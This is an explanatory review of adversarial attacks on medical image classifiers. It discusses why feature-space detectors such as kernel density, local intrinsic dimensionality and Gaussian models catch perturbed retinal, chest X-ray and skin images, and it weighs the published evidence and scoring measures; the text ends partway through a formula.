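# Why adversarial perturbations on medical images may be easier to detect

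## How medical image classifiers are attacked and how attacks are detected

A classifier is a program that sorts images into categories. A medical classifier might sort photographs of the retina by whether they show diabetic eye disease. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer, and the altered image is called an adversarial image. A perturbation too faint for an eye doctor to notice can make the classifier put a photograph in the wrong category.

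Computer scientists have known since 2013 that adversarial perturbations can fool neural networks. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that medical systems share this weakness. That same year, Ma, Niu and colleagues reported in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that perturbed medical images are also easy to detect. Other researchers dispute how reassuring that finding is, and the disagreement is largely about how the attacks work and how to score a detector.

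### From photographs to scans

Privacy rules and the cost of expert labelling limit the number of labelled scans, and training a large network from scratch is usually infeasible (*Performance Evaluation of Transfer Learning Based Medical Image Classification Techniques*, 2025). Engineers therefore adapt a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories.

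Ma and colleagues built their classifiers from ResNet-50, a widely used image network. They replaced its top layer, which assigns the ImageNet categories, with a new layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit per diagnosis, then trained the modified network for 300 passes through the medical images. They trained one classifier on 75,397 retinal photographs (fundus images) to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral, another on 53,219 chest X-rays to recognise a collapsed lung, and a third on 18,438 close-up photographs of skin to tell malignant from benign lesions. On clean test images, the three classifiers were right between 88% and 94% of the time.

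Researchers still adapt ImageNet networks to medical images. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, did so for X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI. They first froze the old layers and trained only the new output layer, then unfroze the last few old layers for fine-tuning. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) uses nearly the same two phases for dental X-rays. Some groups now start from a foundation model, a network trained on a very large and often unlabelled collection that can include medical images. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) reviews over 150 studies of that approach. The experiments that started the dispute over detection used the older ImageNet networks.

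Inside such a network an image passes through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (its activations) into another. The layer just before the output is the penultimate layer. In the networks of Ma and colleagues it holds 128 numbers. The output layer gives each diagnosis $k$ a score, which is a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$l_k(x) = \sum_{n} w_{nk}\, z_n(x) + b_k$$

Here $z_n(x)$ is the $n$-th activation for image $x$, and the weights $w_{nk}$ and the constant $b_k$ are learned in training. The classifier picks the diagnosis with the highest score. The 128 activations can be treated as the coordinates of the image in a 128-dimensional feature space.

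The diagnosis depends only on the point that represents the scan in feature space, so a perturbation that changes the diagnosis must move that point. This makes feature space a natural place to look for traces of an attack. But the point may not end up anywhere unusual, since the perturbed scan of a sick patient could, in principle, land among the scans of healthy patients.

### The perturbation and its budget

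An attacker with no limits could swap in another patient's scan, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that this kind of budget doesn't limit how many pixels can change, so an attacker can change all of them slightly.

Digital images commonly store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255 of the full range. Some papers write 1/256, which is nearly the same. Under a budget of 1/255, a pixel at level 100 can change only to 99 or 101. Experiments sometimes use fractions of a level, down to 0.2/255 in the tests by Ma and colleagues. A change that small exists only in the numbers fed directly to the network, because saving the image in the usual format would round it away.

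*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output, which is how a shift of one brightness level can overturn a diagnosis. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, the size that Ma and colleagues used, contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker shifts every one of them by 1/255 in whichever direction helps, the model's output moves as far as it would if about 590 numbers of average weight changed from darkest to brightest. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its changes mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

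Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), puts the idea into one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(h(x), y)\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's answer $h(x)$ is from the correct label $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel makes the answer worse. FGSM uses only that direction and moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$.

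Three other attacks recur in the medical literature, and all of them work in many small steps:

- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats FGSM with a small step, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, does the same from a random starting point within the budget.
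- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for a perturbation that produces the wrong answer while staying as small as possible. Medical detection studies mostly run a variant with a fixed budget, which takes PGD-style steps to close the gap between the score of the correct diagnosis and that of its nearest rival.

BIM, PGD and the fixed-budget form of CW are closely related attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call BIM and PGD nearly identical and see little use in testing a defence against both. Catching all three attacks is therefore arguably closer to passing one test than to passing three independent ones.

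### What the attacker has to know

All of these attacks need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights. An attacker without them can try a transfer attack, which involves training or downloading a substitute model (the surrogate), computing the perturbation on it, and using the perturbed image against the real target. This can work because an image that fools one network often fools another, even one with a different design and different training images.

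Some attackers have intermediate access, such as being able to submit images to the target model and see its predictions. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider attacks without access to the weights to be closer to what a deployed diagnosis system would face. Even so, most published medical work uses white-box attacks.

### Making the classifier robust, or rejecting the image

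One defense is to build a classifier that labels perturbed images correctly. The main method is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial images along with their correct labels. In Mądry and colleagues' version, an attack searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss on each training image, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training to cut a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method worked less well on harder images. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, was 46% accurate against their strongest white-box attack. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean images, which Dong and colleagues call unacceptable for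 various medical uses.

The other response leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, which flags suspicious images before anyone acts on the diagnosis. A feature-space detector flags an image when the classifier's internal activations for it look unlike those for clean images. Some of these detectors are small classifiers trained on the activations of clean and adversarial images. Others record only where clean images lie in feature space and flag any image that falls far from them. A detector cannot supply the correct diagnosis for an image it flags, so someone still has to read the scan.

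*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) treats the classifier and detector as one system that can either classify an image or reject it. The system is robust on an image if it classifies the clean version correctly and, for every perturbation within the budget, either rejects the perturbed version or classifies it correctly. This standard is demanding because it covers every allowed perturbation. No experiment can try them all, so the results depend heavily on which ones the experimenter tries.

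### Ordinary and adaptive attacks

The standard forms of FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW are ordinary attacks, meaning they are designed only to change the classifier's answer and do not take any detector into account. An adaptive attack is designed to evade detection as well. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define it as an attack built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Attackers often add a second term to the loss, so that each step pushes the image towards both the wrong diagnosis and a low suspicion score from the detector.

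This distinction is easy to confuse with the separate one between white-box and transfer attacks. The attacks that Ma and colleagues ran were white-box, since they used the classifier's own gradients, but they were also ordinary. In a paper on detection, "white-box" may therefore describe an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but doesn't take the detector into account.

Security researchers put little weight on a defence's success against non-adaptive attacks, which are not designed to evade it. Carlini and colleagues judge such tests to be "of very limited utility" and hold that designers should assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the original evaluations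 had attempted adaptive attacks. These were general defences, so the results give reason to suspect that medical detectors can also be circumvented, but do not prove it.

### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each image a suspicion score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which images are rejected. A lower threshold catches more adversarial images but also rejects more clean ones. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska advise choosing the threshold based on whether avoiding false alarms or catching adversarial images matters more in the particular clinic.

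Because results at a single threshold depend on which one is chosen, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which covers all thresholds. *RAID* (2020), which describes a detector for general images, explains the AUC as the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three detectors each score the same ten images, five clean and five adversarial, from 1 (least suspicious) to 10.

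| Detector | Clean images | Adversarial images | AUC | Caught with one false alarm in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 84% | 4 of 5 |
| Near guessing | 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 | 52% | 1 of 5 |
| Reversed | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0% | 0 of 5 |

Five clean and five adversarial images make 25 pairs of one clean and one adversarial image. With the useful detector, the adversarial image that scored 4 outscores three clean images, those that scored 6 and 7 outscore four each, and those that scored 9 and 10 outscore all five. The adversarial image therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, or 84%.

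The last column instead holds the false alarm rate fixed. If the useful detector may reject one clean image in five, it can reject every image that scores above 5. It then wrongly rejects the clean image at 8 and catches the adversarial images at 6, 7, 9 and 10. With no false alarms allowed, it would catch only two adversarial images. Medical studies have larger samples, so they can set a stricter limit. They often report the detection rate at 10% false alarms, which is the share of adversarial images caught when the detector may reject one clean image in ten.

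A detector can have a passable AUC and still miss most attacks when its false-alarm rate is kept low. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) tested one detector on retinal photographs against an attack designed to evade detection. The AUC was 74.2%, meaning that if one adversarial and one clean image were picked at random, the detector would rate the adversarial one as more suspicious about three-quarters of the time. But at a threshold that flagged 10% of clean images, it caught only 20.5% of the adversarial ones. A clinic that can tolerate few false alarms would need a threshold at least that strict.

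The reversed detector in the table is useless as it stands, but its scores separate the two groups perfectly. Rejecting low scores instead of high ones would raise its AUC from 0% to 100%. Guessing produces an AUC of 50%, so an AUC near 0% indicates strong separation. On chest X-rays, Yao and colleagues recorded an AUC of 0.0% for a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the normal range, because their adversarial images sat closer to the centre of that range than clean images did. Flipping the rule would not be enough to fix this detector, since ordinary attacks still score high and would then pass. It would have to reject images that are too close to the centre as well as those that are too far from it.

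### The disagreement

Ma and colleagues hold that perturbations are easy to detect because of the medical images themselves. A perturbation disturbs the features of a scan in a way that stands out, which doesn't happen with an everyday photograph. Yao and colleagues agree that ordinary attacks push the features of medical images far outside the normal range, but they argue that these attacks are easy to detect because they ignore the detector. An attacker who takes the detector into account, they argue, can bring the features back into that range. Under both views, detectors should do very well against ordinary attacks, so success there cannot show which view is correct.

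## The evidence that perturbed medical images are easy to detect

Ma and colleagues attacked their three medical classifiers and found that they could be fooled with smaller perturbations than classifiers of ordinary photographs. They then tried to detect the attacks, which to their knowledge nobody had done with medical images. Their best detectors separated perturbed from clean images almost without error on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs.

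If that result holds up, a hospital could add such a detector to a classifier it already runs. Other groups have since built their own detectors, and in 2026 Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska still reported "unusually high detection rates" on radiological images.

### The test on three kinds of image

Ma and colleagues used about 80% of each classifier's test images to train detectors and the rest to evaluate them. They had 8,515 retinal photographs for training and 2,129 for evaluation, and 6,706 and 1,677 chest X-rays, but only 426 and 107 skin photographs.

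Ma and colleagues kept the images that the classifier diagnosed correctly and attacked each one with four ordinary white-box attacks, FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW, aiming for the opposite diagnosis. BIM took 40 steps, and PGD and CW took 20. They do not state the perturbation budget for the detection tests. In their attack experiments, BIM, PGD and CW fooled the classifiers almost every time with a budget of less than 1/255. If the detection tests used a larger budget, the perturbations could have been easier to detect.

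They trained four detectors on clean and adversarial images, giving each detector different information about the images. The simplest is a random forest, a large set of decision trees, that receives the 128 unprocessed activations of the penultimate layer. Each tree classifies an image by comparing single activations with cut-off values, and the forest combines the trees' classifications.

Another detector first rounds each activation to one of a few levels, producing a coarse code. A support vector machine (SVM) then classifies the image by how closely its code resembles those of stored clean and adversarial examples. *SafetyNet* (2017) introduced this method, using the rounding to make the detector itself hard to attack. A tiny change to an image usually leaves the code unchanged, so an attacker has little or no gradient to follow.

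The other two detectors summarise where an image lies relative to clean ones.

### Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues proposed to measure how crowded an image's surroundings are in feature space. Their measure, kernel density, takes the diagnosis $k$ that the classifier has just given and compares the image with the set $X_k$ of training images that carry that diagnosis:

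$$\text{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of penultimate activations for image $x$, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how close a training image must be to count for much. (Ma and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would make the score grow with distance. The original has it.)

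A training image adds 1 to the sum if it is at the same point in feature space and almost nothing if it is far away. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 1 and that only three training images have the predicted diagnosis. A clean scan at distances 0.5, 1 and 1 from them scores (0.78 + 0.37 + 0.37)/3, or about 0.50. A perturbed scan at distances 2, 2 and 2.5 scores about 0.013, roughly forty times less. If a perturbation makes the classifier label a diseased eye as healthy, the measure compares that image with images of healthy eyes, and the image passes as clean only if its features are close to theirs.

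Two images can have the same density around them and still differ in how their neighbours are arranged. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, therefore measured how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance from the image. (Xingjun Ma led both this study and the medical one.) If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it multiplies the number by four, and in a solid block by eight. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates the dimension, 1, 2 or 3 in these cases, from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_m$ to the $m$ nearest neighbours:

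$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{r_i(x)}{r_m(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The estimate is 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. It is 8.5 for neighbours at distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, because most of them lie near the outer edge, as neighbours do in a space of many dimensions. In an illustration from the 2018 study, a clean and an adversarial example have the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density of 0.92, but the estimate is 1.53 for the clean example and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

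The measure assumes that real images vary in relatively few ways, whereas a perturbation can change every pixel independently. A perturbed image should therefore lie slightly outside the set of real images, with neighbours in many directions. The detector estimates the measure at each layer of the network, choosing neighbours from a batch of 100 clean images. Logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum of its inputs, combines the estimates into one suspicion score. The kernel density detector also uses logistic regression.

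### What the four detectors achieved

The AUCs that Ma and colleagues report, in per cent, are as follows.

| Images | Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Kernel density | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Retina | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 94.20 | 99.63 | 99.52 | 99.20 |
| Retina | Raw deep features | 99.97 | 100 | 100 | 99.99 |
| Retina | Quantized deep features | 98.87 | 99.82 | 99.91 | 99.95 |
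| Chest X-ray | Kernel density | 99.29 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chest X-ray | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 78.40 | 96.92 | 95.20 | 96.74 |
| Chest X-ray | Raw deep features | 99.97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chest X-ray | Quantized deep features | 87.63 | 96.35 | 92.07 | 99.16 |
| Skin | Kernel density | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Skin | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 64.83 | 95.37 | 92.72 | 95.90 |
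| Skin | Raw deep features | 98.65 | 99.77 | 99.48 | 99.78 |
| Skin | Quantized deep features | 86.53 | 89.27 | 95.45 | 93.92 |

Kernel density scored 100% in eleven of its twelve tests, so in each of those some threshold would have caught every perturbed image without a false alarm. The random forest scored at least 98.65% in every test, although it used raw features with no measure of distance or density. Ma and colleagues concluded that the features of perturbed medical images may be fundamentally different from those of clean ones.

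The abstract reports a detection AUC of over 98% against all the attacks. The detectors using kernel density and raw features achieved this. The detector using quantized features passed 98% in only five of its twelve tests, and the one using local intrinsic dimensionality did so in only three, all on retinal photographs. On skin photographs attacked with FGSM, the local intrinsic dimensionality detector had an AUC of 64.83%, which is closer to guessing than to 98%. The skin results are the least certain of the three sets because they rest on at most 107 clean images.

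Ma and colleagues contrast these figures with results on photographs, where they say the same kinds of detector often score below 80% against attacks such as FGSM and BIM. They took the photograph results from earlier papers, and the contrast depends on which results are used. In their 2018 study, kernel density scored 64.92% on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, against a one-step attack like FGSM. It scored 68.38% against a version of BIM that stops as soon as the classifier errs, but 98.70% against a version that runs for a fixed number of steps. The BIM attack on medical images also ran for a fixed number of steps, so the fairer comparison is between 98.70% and 100%.

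Against the one-step attack, local intrinsic dimensionality even scored higher on CIFAR-10 (82.38%) than on chest X-rays (78.40%) or skin images (64.83%). The photograph tests were also harder in one respect, because the detectors had to accept images with random noise as well as clean ones. Ma and colleagues do not mention noisy images when describing the medical tests.

Detectors that use kernel density or raw features still perform very well on medical images, in tests on thousands of retinal photographs and X-rays. But these results apply to attackers who don't try to evade the detector. Ma and colleagues suspected that an attack aimed at the diseased part of an image might get past both the classifier and the detector, and later attacks did defeat such detectors.

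### Attacks missing from the detector's training

All four detectors learn from examples of attacks, but a hospital cannot know in advance which attack it will face. Ma and colleagues report that detectors trained on one attack also work well on attacks that were not in their training data. If different attacks change the features in the same way, a detector needs to learn from only one of them. But the attacks in their study are similar, especially BIM, PGD and this form of CW, so the results are weak evidence that a detector would catch an attack that works differently.

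*Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* reports a less favourable result from a harder version of the test. Watson and Al Moubayed trained a DenseNet-121, another standard image network, to recognise an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They attacked it with PGD and with a form of CW that keeps the total size of the perturbation small instead of capping the change to each pixel. The two attacks therefore differ from each other more than any two that Ma and colleagues used.

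Their kernel density detector classified 83% of images correctly when trained and tested on PGD, and 84% when trained and tested on CW. Accuracy fell to 72% when it was trained on PGD and tested on CW, and to 66% when it was trained on CW and tested on PGD. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, report an AUC of at least 99.29% for chest X-rays. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but a detector with an AUC near 100% should also be able to reach an accuracy near 100%, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

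Watson and Al Moubayed's own detectors use SHAP values, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's prediction, instead of the classifier's activations. In the paper's example, the important pixels of the clean X-ray cluster in the chest, while those of the perturbed versions are scattered across the image. Watson and Al Moubayed trained two ordinary neural networks to tell the SHAP values of clean X-rays from those of perturbed ones, and both were 99% to 100% accurate on the attack they were trained on. On the other attack, their accuracy was between 46% and 65%, so they had mostly learned to recognise one particular attack.

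A different design was more robust. Watson and Al Moubayed trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, on the SHAP values of clean X-rays only. It rebuilds the SHAP values of perturbed X-rays less accurately, and an SVM flags images based on the size of the error. This detector was 88% accurate on PGD and 85% on CW. When the SVM had trained on the other attack, accuracy was still 88% and 86%.

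### Detectors that learn from clean scans

In *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, Li and Zhu took the idea of learning from clean images further and trained their detector without any adversarial images. They argued that the detector of Ma and colleagues works only for the attacks chosen to train it. Their own detector models where clean chest X-rays lie in feature space and rejects any image that falls too far outside that region.

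They trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise 14 conditions, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and took 1,024 activations for each image from the end of the network. They then fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the activations of the clean images. This is the bell curve extended to many dimensions, with a mean $\mu$ that marks the centre of the cloud of images and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how widely it spreads in each direction. The score of a new image with activations $z$ is its log-probability under this model:

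$$\log p(z) = -\frac{1}{2}\left[(z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu) + \log|\Sigma| + d \log 2\pi\right]$$

Here $d$ is the number of activations. Only the first term in the brackets differs from one image to the next. It is the squared distance from the centre, adjusted for how much clean images vary in each direction. Suppose there are two activations, which vary independently among clean images with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An image that is 3 units off centre in the first activation adds 9 to the squared distance, whereas the same 3 units in the second add only 0.36. A small shift can therefore reveal that an image has been perturbed if it lies in a direction in which clean images hardly vary.

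Li and Zhu set the threshold so that 95% of the clean training images passed. They tested the detector on 1,000 clean X-rays and on 1,000 adversarial versions from each of four attacks, FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM. MIM is a variant of BIM that carries momentum from one step to the next. The detector scored 0.936 against FGSM and 0.975 against each of the others. When the attacker computed the perturbations on a surrogate ResNet-50, its scores ranged from 0.903 to 0.958. Two standard outlier-detection methods did worse in every test.

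Li and Zhu call these numbers F1 scores, but they seem to be accuracies. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are adversarial with the share of adversarial images that are flagged, so a system that flags nothing would have an F1 of zero. Li and Zhu give a system with no detector a score of 0.5, which would be its accuracy on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. If so, a detector that caught every adversarial image and wrongly rejected 5% of the clean ones would score 0.975. With the same rate of false alarms, 0.936 means that it caught about 92% of the FGSM images, and 0.903 means that it caught about 86% of the PGD images made on the surrogate.

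FGSM was harder to detect than the stronger attacks, which is consistent with the results of Ma and colleagues, where every detector that fell short of perfect did worst against FGSM. Li and Zhu attribute this to the many steps in stronger attacks, which keep adding to the disturbance in the features. When an attack is computed on a surrogate model, the extra steps disturb the surrogate's features more than the target's, and in that setting FGSM was the easiest attack to detect. If they are right, attacks are easy to detect partly because they disturb the features more than is needed to fool the model.

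These tests allowed large perturbations. Li and Zhu allowed changes of up to 0.02 in the white-box tests and 0.05 in the surrogate tests, or about 5/255 and 13/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues had needed less than 1/255 to fool their X-ray classifier with the multi-step attacks.

The 5% false alarm rate may be less harmful than it sounds. When the detector screened a mix of clean and PGD images, the classifier's AUC on the images let through was 0.820, slightly above its 0.817 on clean images alone. Li and Zhu suggest that the clean X-rays rejected by mistake are unusual ones that would have been hard to classify anyway.

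In *Features Normalisation and Standardisation (FNS)*, Mohandas and Manwani reran the Gaussian detector on the same collection of X-rays and got lower scores, 88.5 out of 100 for FGSM and about 92 for the other three attacks. When they normalised and standardised the activations before fitting the model, the score rose to 100 for all four.

It is unclear why this helped so much. Standardising gives every activation the same spread, but a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix already allows for differences in spread. The gain may come from the normalising step, or from the small constant that both groups add to the covariance matrix to keep the calculation stable. A score of 100 requires zero false alarms, so the threshold used can't have rejected 5% of the clean test images.

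### Retinal cross-sections and the effect of adversarial training

A single Gaussian describes one cluster of points, but a classifier tends to group images into a separate cluster for each diagnosis. *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (Li, Pan and Zhu, 2020) therefore fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several Gaussians, to the clean images of each diagnosis. It used optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section, with 4,000 labelled scans for training and 1,000 for testing. A smaller network, ResNet-18, classified each scan as normal or as showing one of three diseases.

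They also tested whether a more robust classifier makes detection easier. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and semi-supervised adversarial training, in which the network also assigns provisional diagnoses to 1,000 unlabelled scans and trains on adversarial versions of them. They attacked each classifier using PGD with a maximum perturbation of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, and excluded adversarial images that had not fooled the classifier from the detector's test.

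Their measure is the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops, and the AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. The useful detector from the earlier ten-image example scored the clean images 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 and the adversarial ones 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. As the threshold falls from the highest score, precision is 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7 when the detector flags each successive adversarial image, so the AUPRC is the average of these values, 0.85.

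Unlike the AUC, the AUPRC depends on how common attacks are. If each of the five clean scores had ten clean images instead of one, the AUC would stay at 84%, but the AUPRC would drop from 0.85 to 0.54. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of adversarial images in the test.

| Training of the classifier | Successful attacks (of 1,000) | Average AUPRC | AUPRC of guessing |
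|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 885 | 0.852 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial | 580 | 0.892 | 0.37 |
| Semi-supervised adversarial | 136 | 0.973 | 0.12 |

The last column is calculated from the number of successful attacks and the 1,000 clean images. It suggests that semi-supervised training improved detection by more than the rise in AUPRC from 0.852 to 0.973 shows, because far fewer attacks succeeded and guessing would therefore have scored much lower. This assumes that Li and colleagues treated adversarial images as the positive class, which is usual, though they do not say so. If they computed the AUPRC for clean images instead, guessing would score 0.88 with the semi-supervised classifier, and 0.973 would be much less impressive.

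Li and colleagues also counted the whole system's errors, meaning clean scans that it misread or rejected and adversarial scans that it accepted and misread. At this budget, adding the detector to the semi-supervised classifier reduced errors only from 223 to 215 per 1,000 pairs of clean and adversarial scans, because the classifier already diagnosed 86.4% of the adversarial scans correctly. When the attacker's budget doubled, the classifier diagnosed only 17.5% of the adversarial scans correctly, and the detector cut errors by about half, from 912 to 450 per 1,000 pairs.

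With ordinary training, the kind Ma and colleagues used, the detector reduced errors only from 965 to 892. Despite an AUPRC of 0.852, it must have missed most of the successful attacks or rejected a great many clean scans.

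## Why perturbed medical images might stand out

An attack on a scan may be easy to detect because it moves the scan's features far, or because clean scans lie so close together in feature space that even a small move is detectable. Researchers have proposed that medical images produce simple features, that they all look alike, that attacks push features in one fixed direction, and that medical image features are unusually sensitive to small pixel changes.

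### Simple features and shifted attention maps

Most layers of an image network produce a stack of grids, called channels, in which each position responds to one part of the image. Ma and colleagues averaged the channels of a layer to get one map per image, and compared the maps for medical images and photographs. Partway through ResNet-50, medical images produced surprisingly simple shapes compared with the complex ones from photographs. Near the end of the network, medical images often activated a much smaller area of the map than photographs did.

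Ma and colleagues believe this makes attacks on medical images conspicuous. A slight distortion stands out more on a mostly blank map than on one that is already mostly active.

This explanation works only if scans with small active regions also differ little from one another, which Ma and colleagues did not measure. A hypothetical example shows why. Near the end of a standard ResNet-50, the map of a 224-pixel image is a 7 by 7 grid, or 49 positions, which the network then averages into a single number. Suppose that a scan activates 5 positions with a strength of 1, a photograph activates 30, and a perturbation activates 5 more in each. The scan's average doubles, from 0.10 to 0.20, while the photograph's rises by only a sixth, from 0.61 to 0.71. But the absolute rise is the same, and a detector compares that rise with how much the average varies among clean images.

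They also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a classification. On a photograph of a cat, the attack moved the highlighted area from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. On medical images, it moved the highlighted area from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They conclude that attacks disturb a wide area outside the diseased part of the image, and that this makes the features abnormal.

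The evidence for both observations is a handful of example images, though other work gives some support. Dong and colleagues note that the regions that distinguish one diagnosis from another usually cover only a few pixels, which is consistent with the small active regions. The detectors that Watson and Al Moubayed trained on SHAP values show that attacks on chest X-rays shift the important pixels consistently enough for a program to learn the pattern. But Watson and Al Moubayed did not test photographs, so their result cannot show that the shift is larger on medical images.

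A highlighted area outside the lesion also doesn't show that a scan's features are abnormal. When an attack turns a malignant diagnosis into a benign one, the highlighted area may move off the lesion because the classifier no longer relies on it. A clean scan of a healthy patient has no lesion to highlight either, and its features are normal. A more useful test would compare perturbed scans of sick patients with clean scans of healthy ones. Another would confine the perturbation to the lesion, which Ma and colleagues suggested but did not try.

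Their remaining evidence is a set of plots made with t-SNE, a method that maps points from many dimensions to two while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. For all three kinds of medical image and all four attacks, a straight line could almost separate the clean images from the adversarial ones. The plots confirm that the features differ, which the detectors had already shown, but they don't show why.

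### Images that all look alike

Li and colleagues point out that medical images are highly standardised. Hospitals control exposure and quality, and both the foreground and the background look much the same from one patient to the next. A chest X-ray, for example, always shows ribs, lungs and a heart in roughly the same places. Clean scans should therefore lie close together in feature space, where a small shift is enough to move a scan out of the group.

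A disease tends to change one organ or part of an organ, whereas an attack changes pixels all over the image. Li and colleagues argue that the difference between clean and perturbed scans can therefore be clearer than the difference between one disease and another.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a t-SNE plot of retinal cross-sections attacked with PGD. Many perturbed scans lie well away from the clean scans of the diagnosis they imitate. Others lie among the clean scans, which is why they combined their detector with adversarial training. The plot includes no photographs for comparison, so it cannot show that medical images are special in this respect.

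In the same experiments, Li and colleagues also trained a classifier with guided complement entropy, a loss function meant to widen the gaps between categories in feature space. PGD fooled this classifier on 970 of 1,000 scans, compared with 885 after ordinary training, so it was no harder to attack. Yet the detector's average AUPRC rose from 0.852 to 0.927, even though random guessing would have scored about the same in both cases. Since the scans were the same, how much perturbed scans stand out depends on how researchers train the network as well as on how alike the images are.

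Ma and colleagues argue that medical classifiers are easy to fool because medical images have rich biological textures, which they think make the network respond to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. They call this only a partial explanation, since some everyday photographs also have complex textures. Medical images can be richly textured and still homogeneous, because texture is variation within an image and homogeneity is a lack of variation between images. Every retinal photograph, for example, contains a fine web of blood vessels.

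The kernel density detector perfectly separated clean from perturbed retinal photographs, even though the photographs were reportedly taken under a variety of imaging conditions. This result is hard to reconcile with the homogeneity argument, because it means standardised exposure cannot be necessary for easy detection.

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, provide a measurement that bears on how alike medical images are. They compared seven sets of radiology images, including MRI, CT and X-rays, with four standard sets of non-medical images, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For each set they estimated the "label sharpness", which is high when very similar images have different labels:

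$$\hat{K} = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\lVert x_j - x_k \rVert}$$

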